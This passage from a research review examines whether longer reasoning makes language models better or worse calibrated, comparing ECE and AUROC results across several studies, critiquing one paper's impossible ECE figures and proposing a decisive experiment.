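- one that asks it to find flaws and leaves the earlier confidence out

One question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model guessed 1961, with 75% confidence, from an estimate of when the two men were active. The second pass identified this as guesswork and gave 20%. The correct year is 1969.

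Averaged over GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, the neutral prompt raised ECE slightly and both flaw-finding prompts lowered it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mainly on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled. On a chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude got wrong, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% when it was asked for flaws, while Claude found none and its confidence rose from 90% to 95%.

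The lower ECE on SimpleQA is weak evidence that the second pass finds mistakes. Most answers there are wrong, as on HLE, so lowering confidence on every answer would reduce ECE by itself. The harshest prompt also raised ECE on StrategyQA, where most answers are right, as a general lowering of confidence would. Comparing AUROC before and after the second pass would show whether confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

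Some of the drop could come from presenting the answer as another model's work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. But the neutral prompt also mentions "the first model" and didn't help, so the request for flaws probably matters more.

A second round that doesn't ask the model to look for flaws can make calibration much worse. Zeng and colleagues had models answer and then assess their own confidence in the same conversation. For DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA, this raised ECE from 0.324 to 0.551, while Mei and colleagues' flaw-finding prompts improved the same model's calibration on the same benchmark. The result also depends on what the model can read in the second round. Because some providers hide the trace, Mei and colleagues told models to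 write their reasoning in the response, so models with hidden traces judged that explanation instead of the trace.

### The claimed fall and rise

Hiremath and Hiremath define "calibration drift" as an ECE that falls as the reasoning budget grows, then rises beyond some budget. They explain the rise by "lock-in", in which the model commits to a hypothesis at the start, and all later text supports it and raises confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, on 47 trick questions with three random seeds. They set the budget through the prompt, from "answer directly" to an instruction to explore several approaches and check the work.

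The table shows their results. Average confidence is the sum of the accuracy and the gap that they report.

| Budget | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE rises and then falls, the opposite of the claimed U shape. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the curve isn't a clean U but still describe it as consistent with their account.

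The ECE values are also impossible. Like RMS error, ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers. Without thinking, ECE must be at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported 0.044. Averaging over the three seeds doesn't remove the problem, since the same limit holds for each seed.

If the accuracy and confidence figures are right, ECE roughly halved between no thinking and heavy thinking. Confidence was nearly constant, so almost all of the improvement came from higher accuracy. A strict version of lock-in, in which the first hypothesis decides whether the answer is right, can't explain a 28-point rise in accuracy.

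The sample is too small to locate a turning point. With 47 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.07, so the drop from 0.732 to 0.653 could easily be due to chance. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath warn that an unsure model may be more likely to give a response that they can't score. They ran the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without thinking, so its results provide no evidence about thinking budgets.

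They also propose a rule, CABStop, that ends the reasoning when stated confidence exceeds an estimate of accuracy, such as sample agreement, by more than 0.10. They haven't tested it. A model that is almost always 95% to 99% sure would often stop at the first check and return the inflated confidence that triggered the stop. On these 47 questions, stopping early would also have lost some of the accuracy gained from longer reasoning.

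### Models trained to reason

Zeng and colleagues compared models with different training instead of varying the thinking budget. The first, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is an ordinary chat model. The second, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was distilled, meaning that DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples, most of them long traces from a stronger reasoning model. The third, Skywork-OR1-32B, is the distilled model after further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They made the same comparison with 14-billion-parameter models, and also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1.

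The last column of the table is accuracy plus ECE. This sum equals the average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. Otherwise, the true average is lower.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.85 |
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.90 |
| AIME, Skywork-OR1-32B | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.70 |
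| SuperGPQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3% | 0.427 | 0.645 | 0.82 |
| SuperGPQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 60.3% | 0.160 | 0.657 | 0.76 |

On AIME, distillation cut ECE by 0.51 although confidence rose slightly, so the whole gain came from higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning then lowered ECE again while accuracy fell by 14 points, so the model became less confident. AUROC rose at both steps, so part of the improvement on AIME came from confidence better separating correct from incorrect answers, though AIME has only 60 problems. On SuperGPQA, DeepSeek-R1's ECE was less than half of DeepSeek-V3's, but its AUROC was hardly better. Equal-mass and equal-width bins gave almost the same ECE throughout, so the binning rule doesn't explain these differences.

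On factual questions, the mix of questions each model answers matters more. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA (questions about current facts), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined to answer 2,492 questions, while the distilled model declined 76 and Skywork declined 63. Zeng and colleagues therefore scored the questions that all three models answered separately from those that only the reasoning models answered.

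| 32B model | Accuracy, shared | ECE, shared | Accuracy, extra | ECE, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.4% | 0.591 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5% | 0.640 | 3.7% | 0.717 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 17.1% | 0.600 | 3.2% | 0.653 |

On the shared questions, accuracy was almost identical, so the distilled model's higher ECE comes from about 5 points of extra confidence. Skywork lost nearly all of that extra confidence. Both reasoning models had a higher ECE on the extra questions, where they were almost always wrong but still fairly confident. A score over every question a model attempts combines the change in confidence with the change in which questions it attempts.

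Zeng and colleagues also sorted GPQA and SuperGPQA answers by trace length. Answers with longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, and ECE stayed roughly stable up to 10,000 tokens. This doesn't show what would happen if a model thought for longer about the same question, because models tend to write more on questions that are hard for them. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer.

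### Which disagreements remain

Differences in measurement explain much of the conflict. Lacombe and colleagues scored a different target, and Hiremath and Hiremath's ECE values can't be correct. The rise that Mei and colleagues found on wrong answers could occur in a perfectly calibrated model, and Mei and colleagues' benchmark averages agree with Zeng and colleagues' finding that calibration usually improves where accuracy does.

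The conflict over factual questions is harder to settle, because Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. compared the same two models. The distilled model was better calibrated on TriviaQA, but on SimpleQA its ECE was 0.702, against 0.623 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The answer format explains some of this, since the gap on TriviaQA nearly closed when Yoon et al. asked for a probability instead of a label. The questions that Qwen2.5 declined to answer explain some more, but a gap of 0.05 remains on the questions both models answered.

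The difference between TriviaQA and SimpleQA probably reflects what the models know. They answered more than 70% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so a longer trace could bring up real supporting facts. On SimpleQA they were right about 5% to 7% of the time, and a longer trace may mostly add invented support for a guess. The distilled model was more confident in general but no worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, since both models had an AUROC of 0.61 on SimpleQA.

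The studies also cover different ranges of thinking length. Yoon and colleagues went from no trace to a complete one, while Mei and colleagues went from some thinking to more. Calibration could improve as thinking is first added, then level off or get worse as it continues. That would fit both results and the failure of "Wait," to help.

Results for newer models are also mixed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models state before and after solving a problem. Calibration mostly improved after solving, but it barely changed on TriviaQA, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially less calibrated on logic problems. Harder tasks don't consistently make models more cautious. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, models with long reasoning lowered their confidence as tasks got more complex, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence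 grew with difficulty.

The two studies of intervals disagree, although they measure the same thing. If a model gives 95% intervals, about 95% of them should contain the true value. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, only 9% to 44% did. Higher effort produced wider intervals but didn't significantly improve coverage (p = 0.25), perhaps because many intervals were centred on the wrong value. In *QuantSightBench*, higher effort generally helped, though it did little for GPT-5.1. The studies might disagree because averaging over models hides gains in some of them, or because forecasts benefit more from thinking than health statistics that a model either knows or doesn't.

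### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would use the same models and questions at every thinking budget and take every confidence reading from the same traces. It would test about five budgets, for example 0, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and record how many tokens each trace used. It would need open-weight models, because hosted ones don't expose token probabilities and traces. Adding one or two current hosted models would show whether stated confidence and sample agreement behave the same way in them.

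The questions should cover facts, mathematics and science, with easy and hard items in each. Models should be required to answer every question and to state separately whether they would decline if allowed. This keeps the mix of questions fixed while still measuring how often models would decline at each thinking budget. The analysis should use only the questions that have a usable confidence number at every budget, and report how many were excluded.

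About 1,000 questions of each type would be enough to detect moderate effects. If a longer budget changes whether the answer is right on 20% of questions, the change in overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) has a standard error of about √(0.2/N). That is 0.014 for 1,000 questions, 0.026 for 300 and 0.065 for 47. Ten attempts per question at each budget would reduce the standard error and also provide a measure of sample agreement. With 3,000 questions and five budgets, this requires 150,000 traces per model.

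For each budget and reading, the researchers would report accuracy, average confidence, ECE, the Brier score and its parts, and AUROC. They would also track confidence separately on questions whose answers stayed right and those whose answers stayed wrong. If confidence rises equally on both, longer thinking only raises the overall level of confidence, and a correction fitted to labelled answers at each budget would fix that. If it rises more on the wrong ones, AUROC should fall, which would be evidence that reasoning entrenches mistakes.

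Comparing the readings would show where such a change comes from. Answer-token confidence will probably rise with any trace, because the finished trace already contains the answer. If stated confidence in wrong answers rises while sample agreement stays low, the long trace is making the model more confident in an answer that it would rarely reach again. If agreement rises as well, the model is repeating the same mistake across attempts.
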